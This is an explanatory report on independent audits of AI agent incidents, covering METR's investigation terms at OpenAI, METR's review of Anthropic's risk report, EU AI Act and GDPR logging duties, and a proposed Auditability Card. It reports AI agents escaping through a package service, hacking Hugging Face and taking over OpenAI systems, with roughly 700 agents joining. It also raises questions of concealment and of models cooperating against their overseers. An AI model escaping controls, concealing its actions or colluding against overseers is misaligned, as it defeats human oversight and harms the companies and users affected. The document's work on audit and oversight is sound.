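Separation of duties should therefore extend to the audit. Even an honest team tends to check the routes it already knows. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a package service that its designers had thought of as a source of software. The team still has to explain how the workflow works, because it knows the workflow best, but someone else should test the explanation.

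That can be the company's own internal audit department, an auditor it hires, or an outside investigator:

| | Internal audit | Hired auditor | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the widest, including staff and live systems | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the company offers or the law compels |
| Expertise | Knows the business, may know little about AI | Has seen other companies' controls | Often strong on AI, but has to learn the system quickly |
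| Payment | Salary from the company | Fee from the company | Ideally nothing from the company |
| Power to publish | Reports to managers or the board | Usually needs the client's consent | Negotiated, or set by law |

An internal auditor should report to the board, because one who reports to the head of customer support is barely more independent than the support team. A hired auditor wants to be hired again, which creates pressure to report favorably. The board can reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor itself and fixing the fee before anyone knows the findings. An outside investigator may avoid both problems but still depend on the company for access, as METR did at OpenAI.

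### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. OpenAI planned one two-day visit and later invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on site.

The agreement set seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement deferred three questions from METR's published proposal for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Redwood Research notes that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and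 repairs.

These exclusions limit what we can learn about controls from the inquiry. METR examined the agents, so most of the public evidence about which controls failed comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7–13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it received date from 7 July or later, so the difference is small in practice.

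The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or rerun it with one factor changed.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation. The free use supported the work and didn't pay the researchers, but it gave OpenAI control over the pace. OpenAI could have refused METR's request to raise the limit on how much text the analysis could process, though it agreed to increase it from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

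OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR included labeled paraphrases of others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

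The return visits mattered a great deal, because OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts behind the final report after a draft described the gaps in METR's data. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but METR had no right to insist on more access. If OpenAI had held METR to the original two days, the public would have had a report based on a much poorer sample.

### The criticism and METR's reasons

On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms. One argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text, stop the free model use or decline to invite anyone next time. This reader thought the investigators had done a great job and was criticising OpenAI. Another reader called the team far too small and asked why no outsider was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's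 own systems. This second reader also pointed out that analysis by a model that had joined the attack would fail badly if the models were cooperating against their overseers. A third reader mentioned the two return visits in OpenAI's defence.

METR says it takes this approach because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and because it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

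This admission supports the critics' main point, because it means that OpenAI's goodwill influenced the text as well as the access. It doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR did publish conclusions that OpenAI can't have welcomed, including that about 700 agents joined the attack. The influence more likely affected what METR emphasized and which questions went unasked, and readers can't check either.

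The disagreement is largely about what the alternative was. METR's terms seem reasonable if there would otherwise have been no outside investigation, but METR and OpenAI have set a weak precedent if firmer terms were available or a law could have required them. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI favour a legal approach. They say no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and they propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR.

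METR has also proposed that companies voluntarily keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally conduct those investigations, or at least review them.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

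### What Anthropic's public report left out

METR's work on Anthropic shows that access to unpublished evidence can change an outside auditor's assessment. Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

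METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and training. The reason matters because low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not last as the models improve, whereas good monitoring could continue to help. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

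A smaller company's summary can mislead in the same way even if every sentence in it is true. For example, it might give the number of planted events that the monitor flagged but omit the number that staff stopped in time. Only somebody who has seen both numbers can correct the misleading impression.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duties to keep logs. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. They would not normally apply to an agent that answers questions about late parcels.

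Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider is the company that develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A firm that builds a recruitment agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

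The Act specifies which fields a log needs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a company might keep logs for six months and still be unable to prove who approved an action. The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap, since a model provider may delete its copies of requests after 30 days and the deployer may be unable to stop it.

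Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, so none of the three articles applies yet. Once they do, a breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If the GDPR covers its customers' data, the support company must already document every personal data breach, including the facts, the effects and the remedy. It must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR doesn't specifically require a log of the agent's actions, but a company without one will struggle to document how B's address reached A.

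Standards can supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, has a control that calls for event logs at least while a system is in use. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC included it in their work to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission officially lists a standard for that purpose, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though it may choose to comply another way.

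An Illinois law goes further on audits than any US federal law. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, signed in July, will require large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

At the federal level, there are only commitments by companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The task force's deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

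At an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes made auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight. They placed it in the design and development stage, which fits the evidence that nobody can recover a field the harness never recorded. They also spread the responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them controls the whole workflow.

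| Measure | Whom it covers | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates | Yes |
| GDPR breach records | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | Already applies | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
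| White House Accord | Six companies | Auditors by 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 | No |
| ISO/IEC standards | Organisations that adopt them | On adoption | No, unless a contract or law says so |
| Singapore principles | Anyone who builds or uses agents | None | No |

### Confidentiality and security

Companies have good reason to be careful about what they disclose, because transcripts contain customers' details and reading them to investigate one leak can expose many more people. Nian and colleagues argue that companies should design their evidence with cost and privacy in mind, not give up on audits. If a company keeps coded records apart from the full text, an auditor can start with the coded records and ask for particular messages only when a rule depends on their wording.

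Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to assess, since only the company knows what a competitor could learn from a passage. One solution is to give the auditor everything and publish a shorter version in which the auditor states whether the omissions affect the conclusions. METR's report on OpenAI did this. Readers then have to trust the auditor's word, which is another reason it matters who pays the auditor and who decides whether to invite it back.

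A detailed report could also help attackers repeat an intrusion. The auditor can tell the affected companies first, wait until they have repaired the flaw, and then publish the type of flaw and its consequence but not the method. The delay needs a fixed end, or a company could keep a report secret by never finishing the repair. The auditor's access is also a risk, so it should be read-only where possible, expire when the work ends and be logged like that of any other account.

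An auditor can also keep its tests secret from the company. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, an evaluator tested a Google model without revealing the test prompts to Google. Staff at Google DeepMind expect such secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments. The pilot weakens the argument that a serious test requires one side to reveal its secrets to the other, but it covered only a model. To audit a whole workflow, the auditor also needs the company's logs.

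### What to give the auditor and what to report

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with answers to six questions about an agent system. According to their sample card for Aegis, the tool that checks and records tool calls, Aegis captures only part of the chain of delegation and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. These limits are probably the most useful part of the card, because an auditor can use them to decide where to look for other evidence.

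The card relies on the company's own description, and the paper gives no guidance on how much coverage is good enough. The evidence behind the proposal also comes entirely from tools that some of the researchers built, and they ask for independent replication. So an auditor should treat each answer as a claim to test. For the support company, the card and the material needed to test it might look like this:

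| Question on the card | Company's answer | What the auditor should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with arguments and results | The records, and the mail server's and database's own logs |
| Which stages of a run do they cover? | Drafts, blocked attempts, approvals and sent emails, but not restorations | Full transcripts, including the text behind any summary |
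| Which rules can a program check? | Approval before sending; no email after a read of another customer's record | The written rules and the fields each one needs |
| How far can the records trace responsibility? | To the agent, the operator and the approver | Lists of agents, owners, credentials and configuration changes |
| What protects the records? | A hash chain, with the latest hash deposited outside | The deposited hashes, directly from whoever holds them |
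| What happens if logs are missing? | The model provider keeps copies for 30 days | Permission to request those copies before they expire |

The auditor also needs rights that no document can replace: to interview staff without their manager present, plant test events, ask for more data when they find a gap in a sample, and report any refusal.

The auditor's report should then state:

- who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the company supplied free tools or computing;
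- who set the questions and dates, and which relevant questions the agreement excluded;
- which records the auditor requested, received and didn't receive;
- how complete the records are, with the method behind the estimate;
- which AI models helped with the analysis, whether any of them took part in the incident, and how much of their work a person checked;
- which findings rest on independent records and which on the company's or the agent's own account;
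- which rival explanations the auditor tested, and which remain open;
- what the public version leaves out, who decided that, and whether the omissions would change a reader's conclusions.
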